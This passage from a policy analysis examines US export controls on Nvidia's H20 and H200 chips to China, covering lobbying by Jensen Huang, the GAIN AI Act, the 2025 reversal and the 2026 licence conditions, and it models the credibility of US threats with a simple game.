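Huang's access to President Trump probably mattered more. Huang testified that he and Trump personally negotiated the government's share of H200 sales to China. Trump opened at 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). On the October quarter's $2.4 billion of sales, a 25% share is $600 million less than a 50% share.

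With other buyers waiting, Trump's opening demand for a 50% share might have ended the trade, much as a ban would. If Nvidia charged $30,000 for an H200 and had to hand over half, it would earn more by selling the chip to anyone else who offered more than $15,000.

Nvidia also pledged $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, more than twice the cost of the lobbying effort that CBS described. Barber (2026), in *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings*, asks whether the pledge and Huang's access changed how the government assessed the security risks, and proposes comparing Nvidia's treatment with that of other companies trying to sell advanced chips to China. AMD, the obvious comparison, got the same 15% arrangement as Nvidia for its China chip in August 2025, which suggests that at least that decision was about more than one company's favours.

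### The argument that sales keep China dependent

Huang's main argument was about security. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report that he largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips is good for the United States, because the sales discourage China from developing alternatives and keep it dependent. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he has also argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

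By December 2026, Huang was arguing for sales of newer chips as well as older ones. He testified that selling China chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

The argument that chip sales keep China dependent only partly supports making threats. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to stop the sales, and Nvidia would lobby hard against stopping them. In Bapat and Kwon's terms, more sales raise π, which increases both what the target could lose and the firm's stake in evading or preventing a cutoff. Chinese officials can also follow the argument, so if Nvidia's chief executive explains that sales keep China dependent, Beijing has a good reason to limit them.

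Nvidia has also provided information about whether controls are working. In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath in December 2026, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* notes that he gave his earlier assurances while trying to build Nvidia's business in China. Officials who relied on those assurances would have underestimated how much enforcement the controls needed.

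### The GAIN AI Act

Chipmakers sometimes face opposition from within their own industry. In 2025, some of Nvidia's largest customers supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October.

Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, supported the proposal. All three need large numbers of AI chips, so a rule that put American buyers first would have helped them directly. Nvidia replied that it did not deprive American customers to serve others, and that the act would restrict competition.

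This split follows from the chip shortage. When chips are plentiful, an export ban hurts the seller and does little for other buyers. When they are scarce, each chip that China doesn't get is available to an American company, which may lobby for the ban. Scarcity therefore reduces *c*, because the seller loses less and some other American companies gain.

Huang met Trump and Republican senators in early December 2025. Congressional negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill, and within days Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. White House officials had also reportedly urged Congress to drop the act, so Nvidia and the administration wanted the same outcome. The act did not tie chip sales to any demand on Beijing. If it had passed, it would have worked as a form of denial and left Washington with fewer sales it could threaten to withhold.

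### The lobby for tighter controls

Nvidia's opponents include AI developers, senior security officials and members of both parties in Congress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes for chips and against Chinese AI companies. Its security argument may still be right, but officials have as much reason to check its claims as Nvidia's.

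Supporters of tighter enforcement inside the administration in 2026 included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. Caputo and Curi report that Elon Musk, whose companies also buy AI chips, sided with them when Trump called him for advice.

Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected in 2025 to the government taking a share of H20 revenue, saying export controls "aren't bargaining chips". Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that interviewed Huang in December 2026, called for export-control legislation before the end of the year.

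Most of these critics want to withhold the chips whatever Beijing does, which affects a threat differently from denial. Their influence raises both *p*, the chance of a cutoff if China refuses a demand, and *q*, the chance of one if it complies. Nvidia's influence lowers both. The difference, *p* − *q*, determines whether the target complies. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.4 when the critics dominate, a difference of 0.4. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.05 when Nvidia dominates, the difference is 0.45. Chipmaker lobbying could therefore help a threat succeed if it lowers Beijing's estimate of *q* more than its estimate of *p*.

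If Nvidia and the security officials each win some of the time, the U.S. government may be unable to make either its threats or its promises credible. Chinese officials could expect Nvidia to delay a cutoff if China refuses a demand, and the security officials to impose new controls even if China complies.

### Pressure on export-control staff

Bapat and Kwon's model treats the sender as a single actor that chooses how much effort to spend on enforcement. In the US government, political appointees can also press the officials who handle individual cases. BIS answers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire.

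In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, two of the three said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Those departments could appeal to the president, but Trump had already decided to allow the sales.

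The report is evidence of pressure from above, but it doesn't by itself show that Nvidia asked for that pressure. Kessler may simply have been carrying out the president's policy. BIS had also approved many exports before the autumn. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House records of licences for Nvidia and AMD chips, granted between December 2025 and May 2026 and marked "Approved, not shipped". If the pressure began only after May, it can't explain those approvals.

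Teter's testimony shows Nvidia's role more directly. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for H200 exports in early 2026. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. He combined their comments and, at Kessler's request, presented the companies' position on a call with several US government departments. The committee describes this as helping to write the conditions, but the comments don't show which changes the government accepted.

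Agencies often consult the companies they regulate, and a seller may need to know whether its customers can meet a condition. But here the customers were from the target country, so they learned what Washington was considering before it had decided, and could argue for weaker terms through an American company that wanted the same sales. In the threat game, the target is uncertain about the sender's costs and intentions, and this kind of consultation reduces that uncertainty.

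BIS's enforcement staff seem to have been more independent. Teter testified that he asked them about their investigation of Megaspeed, after Kessler had directed him to the right officials. They reportedly answered that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an ongoing investigation.

Senior officials could still hold up measures that the president had approved. Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved measures against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. At the meeting on 5 November, Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. Others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead, and Lutnick then offered to develop some options and come back. The government had not acted by 11 November.

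This account comes from six unnamed people, and the officials it quotes are critical of Lutnick. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. Even so, the account describes a dispute about *c*. Lutnick thought Chinese retaliation would be an additional cost of acting, while his colleagues thought the United States was already bearing it.

Delays like these weaken a threat even if the president is determined. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 90% chance that the president would order a cutoff after a refusal, but only a 40% chance that the Commerce Department would carry out the order. The threat's credibility is then 36%. If a cutoff would cost China 100, a concession would cost it 30 and *q* is 10%, China would concede if it were sure the department would carry out the order. Given its doubts about the department, it refuses, because (0.36 − 0.1)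 × 100 is 26, which is less than the 30 a concession would cost.

Orders to act against suspected smugglers are an imperfect guide to how the government would handle a cutoff of licensed sales, because BIS can suspend a licence at once, without first proving where a company's chips went. Trump also gave the three approvals in private, so he faced little audience cost when no action followed. A public deadline would have given him more reason to overrule his commerce secretary.

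### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned in the week of 9 November 2026 over allegations of affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she was a spy, and Huang told Congress that he didn't believe she was one. The scandal affected export policy because it linked Nvidia's chief executive to the company at the centre of the suspected smuggling, just as his opponents were pressing Trump to act on it.

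With Huang gone, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia's board also set up a national security committee. In the model, the government would need less enforcement effort *x* if the board made Nvidia turn away risky customers. There is no evidence yet that the committee has had this effect.

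Huang was back at Nvidia in less than two weeks, according to CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026). Barber, citing *The New York Times*, writes that Trump had urged Huang to fight for his job two days before Nvidia announced his resignation. Stanciuc's *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pushed the board to bring him back.

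Trump later claimed that the reinstatement had prevented a market collapse. Whether or not he was right, the remark is evidence of how he views the sender cost. If he thinks losing Nvidia's chief executive could bring down the market, he would presumably also worry about the effect of a large loss of Nvidia's sales. He made the claim publicly, so Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion.

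### Whether lobbying changed policy

The negotiation over the government's share of H200 sales is the clearest case of influence. Huang testified under oath that there was an opening demand, a counter-offer and a settlement between the two. His account shows that he changed the terms of the trade, but not that he changed Trump's mind about allowing it, since Trump was already asking for a share of the proceeds.

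The decision to allow H200 sales is harder to explain. AsiaOne reports that it followed months of lobbying by Huang, but it also followed Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. Trump might have allowed the sales because he wanted to preserve the truce with China, because he wanted to raise revenue, or because he accepted Huang's argument about dependence. Any of these motives would have produced an announcement at about the same time. The H20 decision of July 2025 is hard to explain for the same reason, because Nvidia's lobbying coincided with negotiations over magnets.

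Huang reportedly persuaded Lutnick to resist in 2026, but Lutnick's stated objection was the risk of a trade war, which a commerce secretary could fear without being persuaded by Nvidia. Teter's frequent contact with Lutnick gave Nvidia an opportunity to influence the delays, but the published accounts don't show that it asked for them.

Decisions against Nvidia help set an upper bound on lobbying's influence. The government imposed controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024 despite the industry's complaints, and restricted the H20 in April 2025. The November 2026 controls are especially useful evidence because Nvidia's interests and the truce with Beijing were both reasons not to impose them. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule themselves, and may have lost patience with the Commerce Department.

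Huang's absence that month is a poor test of his influence. The controls came out within days of his resignation, but the scandal that removed him also strengthened the case for controls, and Trump had approved action against suspected diversion before Huang resigned. The rule stayed in force through early December after Huang returned, even though the president had just helped him get his job back.

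## The H20 restriction of April 2025 and its reversal

In April 2025, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Three months later, it promised to grant the licences. American officials gave several reasons for the change, some of them contradicting what they had said in June. The reason matters to a Chinese official trying to estimate Washington's resolve. If the government gave way because Nvidia was losing money, it would probably give way again, but if it traded the chips for something it wanted more, it might have been willing to bear the cost for much longer.

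### The licence requirement

Members of Congress from both parties had been asking for limits on the H20 since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the AI industry with a chatbot that relied partly on H20s. The chip is much slower at calculation than Nvidia's best products, but its fast memory makes it good at inference, which means running a trained model for users.

Officials spent months preparing the controls, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Staff shortages at BIS slowed them, but they were ready to act in the second week of April. Huang then attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, and the White House put the plan on hold. One of NPR's sources said Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres.

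The pause was very short. NPR published its story on 9 April, the same day that the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 and any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or the same speed of connection to other chips. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) disclosed the requirement to investors on 15 April and did not describe any demand on Beijing.

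The long public debate over the restriction gave Chinese companies plenty of warning, and they tried to stockpile H20s. NPR cites a report that leading Chinese technology firms bought $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April, so most of these purchases were probably orders it had not yet filled. Chinese buyers therefore seem to have received only a fraction of the chips they wanted.

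### The July promise

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. By then, the American side badly wanted China to resume exports of rare earth magnets. Before the London talks, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Washington would ease some export controls in return, but Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that he ruled out doing so for the H20.

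Bessent was just as firm after the talks, telling a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" and citing the H20 restriction as evidence that the administration was tightening its controls (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). On 12 June, a congressman asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any controls to gain leverage in trade talks. Kessler denied it and said BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy.

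Huang met Trump in the Oval Office in the second week of July. On 14 July, Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it that "licenses will be granted".

The licences took several more weeks. According to a *Financial Times* account cited in heise online's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China*, Huang waited in vain for the government to keep its promise, then got the first licences after meeting Trump again in early August. The *South China Morning Post* noted that it was unclear how many licences BIS had issued, which companies could buy the chips, or how much the permitted sales were worth.

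### The 15% arrangement

On 11 August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. According to the Associated Press' *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025), he had first asked for 20%, and Huang negotiated it down. According to Capital Brief, Trump recalled telling Huang that Nvidia should pay the United States something in return for the "release" he was granting.

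Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press that the arrangement was probably unconstitutional because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration called the payment a fee, but he thought 15% of sales revenue was plainly a tax and doubted that the arrangement would last. The White House press secretary said on 12 August that the Commerce Department was still working out the details and that other companies might get similar terms, according to The National (2025).

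Two weeks later, in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that some Chinese customers had licences but that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. The 15% share of revenue was still only an expectation, and Nvidia warned investors that a request for such a share could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that didn't have to pay, according to Fortune. For the H200, the administration used a 25% tariff instead.

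The payment is unlikely to explain the July promise, since nobody mentioned it publicly until August. It might explain some of the delay between the promise and the licences, if the two sides were negotiating over it during those weeks.

The arrangement also raised the question of what the government had gained by restricting the H20. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that when Bessent was asked whether the government was putting a price on national security, he replied that the H20 raised no national security issue. But the government had restricted the chip in April because of the risk that it would be used in Chinese supercomputers. If Bessent was right in August, the benefit of withholding the chip, *b*, was close to zero, and Nvidia had lost billions of dollars for very little. If the April reason was right, the government was giving up some security partly in return for revenue,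 which Scissors compared to cutting the defence budget.

### Beijing discourages purchases

When the H20 returned, Chinese authorities cited American experts as saying that such chips had mature technology for location tracking and remote shutdown, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents, Fortune (2025) reported. Huang said the accusation surprised him because the same government had "requested and urged us to secure licenses for the H20s for some time". Beijing later told companies to stop buying the chip.

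Kress said in late August that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the geopolitical problems eased. The problems did not ease, and Nvidia sold very few H20s under the licences.

If Huang's account is accurate, Beijing asked for the chip and then discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing may have wanted American supply as a fallback while Chinese companies learned to manage without it. Different parts of the Chinese government may also have disagreed.

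Another reason, according to unconfirmed reports, was that remarks by Lutnick had angered Chinese officials. On 15 July, he had said on American television that Washington sold China only its "fourth best" chip. Quartz quotes him as wanting to sell enough of them to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Such remarks would give the Chinese government good reason to limit purchases, whatever it thought of the chip.

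### Lobbying as the cause

The main evidence that lobbying led to the reversal is its timing. OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China* reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report, in which two people familiar with the July meeting said Huang had pressed Trump to restart the sales. Huang made his usual argument about losing the Chinese market to local rivals. Nvidia announced the change within days.

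In a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), Democratic congressmen Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks cited a report in the same newspaper that Trump had decided by the end of the hour-long meeting. They inferred that he had not consulted the departments that normally review such a decision. Trump's account of giving Huang a "release" in return for a payment also makes the decision sound like a response to Huang's request.

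Huang disagreed. "I don't think I changed his mind", he told reporters in Beijing on 16 July. He said the decision had been entirely up to the two governments and their trade talks, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* (2025). His denial is weak evidence, because claiming credit would have embarrassed Trump and given Congress another reason to investigate.

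The events of April are a better argument that lobbying alone does not explain the reversal. Huang had access to Trump then too, and the White House reportedly paused the restriction after the dinner, but the government imposed it within days. Something else must have made his case more persuasive by July, or at least made the White House more willing to act on it. The magnet shortage is an obvious possibility.

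### An exchange for rare earths

Lutnick gave this explanation most directly, telling Reuters on 15 July, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2025). He also said on television that American negotiators had told the Chinese side sales would resume, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025).

Bessent now called the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", though a month earlier he had denied any exchange of chips for rare earths. When a reporter asked again whether there had been a quid pro quo, he said "it was all part of a mosaic", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also described the decision as part of the trade negotiation.

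China's commerce ministry contradicted them three days later. It said that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and had since "taken the initiative" to allow H20 sales (translated in Wang 2025, *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*). The dates fit this account, since reports that Washington had lifted its curbs on chip-design software appeared on 3 July, eleven days before Nvidia's announcement (The Strategist, *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*).

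Both governments had reasons to distort their accounts of the reversal. Lutnick was facing criticism in Congress and could make the reversal look better by naming something the United States had received in return. Beijing could avoid owing anything for the H20 by calling the reversal an American initiative. Bessent's denial in June is also weaker evidence against a deal than it looks, since a negotiator might not want to admit in public that a security control was negotiable.

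Shaheen (2025), a Democratic senator, asked Lutnick what the administration had sought and secured in return for relaxing the controls. No published text lists the H20 among the terms, so the evidence for a specific exchange is thin. There is much stronger evidence that rare earths influenced the decision more generally. Washington wanted shipments of rare-earth magnets to continue, and officials who wanted a calmer relationship with Beijing could offer relaxed H20 controls as an easy concession.

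### Keeping China dependent

Lutnick was also explaining policy when he made his remark about addiction. He thought China could make its own chips, and he wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what China could build so that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips. Sacks similarly told The Daily Wire that the United States shouldn't sell China its best chips, but that competition from American companies could stop Huawei from dominating its home market and then using it to expand abroad.

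The Rhodium Group, a research firm, saw this as the start of a "sliding scale", in which Washington would allow better American chips as Huawei improved. With a fixed limit, Huawei would take over the Chinese market as soon as it could match the permitted American chip. Trump approved the much faster H200 that December, which fits this reading and is some evidence that officials believed the argument and weren't just using it to defend a decision made for other reasons.

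But the argument for the dependence strategy was as good in April as in July, so it can't by itself explain why the government restricted the H20 and then reversed course. Huang had also been making the argument for months and may have influenced the policy by persuading officials of it, so lobbying and the dependence strategy are hard to separate as explanations.

### Chinese substitutes

If China can already make an equivalent chip, withholding the American one only reduces Nvidia's sales. Bessent said in July that the government would approve licences if it judged that China had a similar chip, and suggested that Huawei and others had one. Trump said in August that Huawei had "a chip that does the same thing". Officials' descriptions of the H20 also became less flattering as the policy changed. Bessent called it "a very upper-end chip" in June, Sacks called it "heavily deprecated" in July,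 and Trump called it "obsolete" in August.

In a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that the H20 should instead be compared with the chips that Chinese companies could actually buy in large numbers. Kessler had estimated in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, whereas Moolenaar expected American companies to install more than 14 million AI chips that year. He added that the H20 had better memory than anything Huawei could produce.

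Later estimates also show a large gap in quantity. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Feith favours strict controls and chose his evidence accordingly, but Chinese buyers' behaviour supports him. Two people told Reuters that Chinese firms scrambled to place orders when Nvidia announced that sales would resume. The firms would have had less reason to hurry if Huawei could have supplied them.

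Officials may still have believed that substitutes were available. Mukherjee (2025) suggests in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* that Huang's argument gained support in the White House as Huawei unveiled a competing system. If so, the substitutes explanation fairly describes what some officials thought, even though it is a poor account of what Chinese companies could buy.

The evidence suggests that the magnet shortage and Huang's lobbying both contributed to the reversal. The shortage made Washington want to ease tensions, and Huang offered a reason to choose the H20 as the concession and had the access to press for it. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much each mattered.

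### What a target should infer

The four explanations have different implications for a later threat. If lobbying caused the reversal, the sender cost, *c*, matters more to the president than the April decision suggested, and Chinese officials should expect him to give way over other chips too. If magnets caused it, China had raised *c*, which may fall once American companies have other suppliers. If the dependence argument caused it, *b* is lower, since a government that thinks sales weaken Huawei has less to gain from stopping them. Substitutes also lower *b*, but only for chips that China can match, so the H20 case would be a poor guide to a threat over Nvidia's newest products.

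Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to estimate how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that before the reversal Chinese officials saw a 60% chance that Washington was resolved, meaning that it would bear the cost of a long cutoff. Suppose they also thought that a resolved government would reverse such a restriction 20% of the time, and an unresolved one 70% of the time.

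Of 100 governments that fit this description, 60 would be resolved, and 12 of those would reverse. The other 40 would be unresolved, and 28 of those would reverse. Only 12 of the 40 reversals would come from resolved governments, so a target that sees a reversal should lower its estimate of the probability that the government is resolved from 0.60 to 0.30.

Now suppose a trade bargain was on offer and even a resolved government would accept it half the time. Then 30 resolved governments would reverse, along with the same 28 unresolved ones, and the estimate would fall only to about 0.52.

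| What the target believes about the reversal | Chance that a resolved sender reverses | Chance that an unresolved sender reverses | Estimated chance that the sender is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no trade bargain | 20% | 70% | 0.30 |
| A bargain made a resolved sender more likely to reverse | 50% | 70% | 0.52 |
| A bargain made both kinds of sender more likely to reverse | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
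| The first two accounts are equally likely | 35% | 70% | 0.43 |

These differences could decide whether a later threat works. Suppose again that China would lose 100 from a cutoff and 30 from a concession, and that there is a 10% chance Washington cuts off the chips even if China complies. China then complies only if it puts the probability that Washington will carry out the threat above 0.40. If resolved governments always carry out their threats and unresolved ones never do, China would comply if it put the probability that Washington is resolved at 0.52 and refuse at 0.30. At 0.43 it would only just comply, so the confusion over Washington's motives itself damaged the credibility of later threats. An administration that wanted to protect its credibility would have documented the bargain, if there was one.

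The bargain is less reassuring once we account for how long a cutoff lasts. If China would lose 100 from a year-long cutoff and the losses build evenly, it would lose only 25 from one that ends after three months, which is less than the 30 it would lose by conceding. China would then refuse even if it were certain that Washington would start the cutoff. The H20 restriction lasted roughly three months before the US government promised to lift it. If Chinese officials think they can end the next cutoff just as quickly by withholding magnets, Washington's resolve won't help much.

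### Whether the reversal broke a threat

A defender of the administration could object that it never made a threat. The April requirement addressed the risk of Chinese supercomputers and came with no demand, so China had not refused anything and Washington had not backed down. Research that finds backing down from a sanctions threat harms the sender doesn't apply here. Lutnick described the measures Washington took after the Geneva talks differently. CNN quotes him as saying, "When they didn't deliver the rare-earth magnets, we put on our countermeasures." China could get those measures lifted by delivering the magnets.

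The objection is strong in terms of the threat game. A sender that has made no threat incurs little or no audience cost, *a*, if it changes its mind, so it compares only *b* with *c*. The reversal suggests that by July the government thought *c* was greater than *b*. It doesn't show what the government would do after a public threat, when *a* would also count. Since a high *c* makes assurance easier, the reversal may even have made an American promise to keep supplying chips more believable.

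Bessent weakened this defence when he said that the H20 had been a negotiating chip all along. If he was right, the restriction came with an unstated demand, and Washington lifted it after getting at least part of what it wanted. Chinese officials might then conclude that the United States keeps its side of a bargain. They might also notice that Washington had given up a security measure to regain access to magnets that American companies could buy freely until April.

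The reversal also did damage whether or not there was a threat. The government had told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely but gave way in three months, so Chinese officials have reason to doubt that the next "indefinite" restriction will last. Allied governments may doubt it too. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own companies' sales to China when Washington was prepared to trade its restrictions away. Their doubts would make a later cutoff easier to evade, because some of the equipment China needs to make its own chips comes from allied countries.

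## The H200 licences and the tighter controls of November 2026

In December 2025, five months after promising to license the H20, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The United States had barred H200 exports to China until then and still banned direct exports of the newer Blackwell chips (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

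The availability of Chinese substitutes, which officials had cited to defend selling the H20, doesn't easily explain the decision. Chinese companies still couldn't match the H200 almost a year later, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The other explanations for the H20 reversal could also apply here, and each gave Beijing another reason to doubt that Washington would maintain a cutoff.

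### The conditions on a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their total processing performance was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly how many trillion calculations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

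To qualify, the exporter has to certify that:

- the exports won't delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the model to China won't exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that nobody barred from using the chips can do so remotely;
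- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States, though it may test only a sample of the chips.

BIS didn't ask the Chinese government for anything in return, so Beijing couldn't secure the licences by making a concession.

The testing condition requires H200s made in Taiwan to pass through the United States, where the government charges its 25% tariff. Exporters can't avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, since BIS kept the presumption of denial for that route. The tariff gives Washington a financial reason to let the sales continue, which should make a promise of supply slightly more believable.

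The 50% cap makes such a promise less believable. American customers will buy fewer H200s as they move to newer models, and once they stop buying them, the number China may buy will stop rising. Chinese buyers could therefore run out of permitted supply without any new decision in Washington.

The first condition also makes it harder to estimate what a cutoff would cost Nvidia. If other buyers are waiting for H200s, Nvidia loses very little from losing a Chinese order. But it can truthfully certify that its exports delay nobody in the United States only if American customers aren't waiting. So if the certification is true, either the replacement buyers are in other countries or a cutoff would cost Nvidia more than one would expect from the general chip shortage.

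### How few chips arrived

By May 2026, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* cites a *Financial Times* report that the licences allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips.

Almost no H200s had reached China by the summer. On 14 July, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin.

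Beijing caused most of the delay. Its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. In July, officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, but Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

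| Number of H200s | What the number covers | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000,000 | Sales Washington would allow, if all ten companies had the maximum allowance | August 2026 |
| Fewer than 200,000 | Purchases Beijing might approve | July 2026 |
| About 20,000 | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | August 2026 |
| About 10,000 each | Deliveries to several large internet companies | November 2026 |
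| About 600,000 | Chips in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland | November 2026 |

If five companies had received 10,000 chips each by November, together they would have had 5% of the million chips that Washington was apparently willing to allow. Small quantities also arrived through intermediaries.

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would cover only about 80,000 chips at JPMorgan's estimate of $3 billion per 100,000. Nvidia may still have owned many of the remaining chips, since it was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s in August, most of them built for Chinese customers. That stock would be worth about $15 billion, more than three times the H20 charge of 2025, although Nvidia could sell H200s elsewhere much more easily than H20s.

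### Why Beijing held the chips back

Chinese companies wanted more H200s than Beijing let them have. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne.

Officials may have distrusted American supply, or they may have wanted to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers as industrial policy. Either motive would lead a government to restrict imports, so the restrictions alone don't show which mattered more.

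Fear of a cutoff does not explain well why 600,000 chips were left in Hong Kong. A government that expected a cutoff would normally encourage companies to stockpile, as companies tried to do with the H20 in early 2025. Distrust explains the refusal better if officials were worried that the chips could be shut down remotely, a concern they had raised about the H20, or that developers would become used to Nvidia's software.

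Beijing also reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference and to reserve the H200s for training. The H200 is especially useful for training, so this fits an industrial policy of admitting American chips mainly where Chinese ones were weakest. But a government that feared a cutoff might divide the work the same way, because a company can finish a training run with the chips it has, while an online service needs more chips as it gains users.

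The timing of Beijing's changes to its limits would be better evidence of its motives. If the main motive is industrial policy, officials are likely to loosen the limits when Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand and tighten them as Huawei's output grows, whatever Washington does. If it is distrust, they are likely to tighten the limits after new American controls and loosen them after a believable promise of supply.

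The events of mid-2026 slightly favour the industrial-policy explanation. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that exporters needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Within three months, Beijing let in its first sizeable deliveries of H200s, although Washington had offered no new assurance. This is only one episode, and Chinese officials may have given way to companies desperate for computing power.

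Washington could run a stronger test by offering a supply contract with a large automatic penalty for stopping deliveries. If Beijing still refused the chips, doubt that deliveries would continue could hardly be the main reason.

Beijing's treatment of a less powerful Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, could also help explain its limits on the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of these graphics cards in 2026, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, but the orders don't show whether Beijing will let the cards in. The cards comply with US export limits, but Washington could restrict them as it did the H20, and they probably compete more directly with Chinese chips than the H200 does. If Beijing lets them in freely, neither a general distrust of American supply nor industrial policy would explain the H200 limits very well. Officials might instead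 be worried about something specific to the H200, such as tampering during its stop at an American laboratory.

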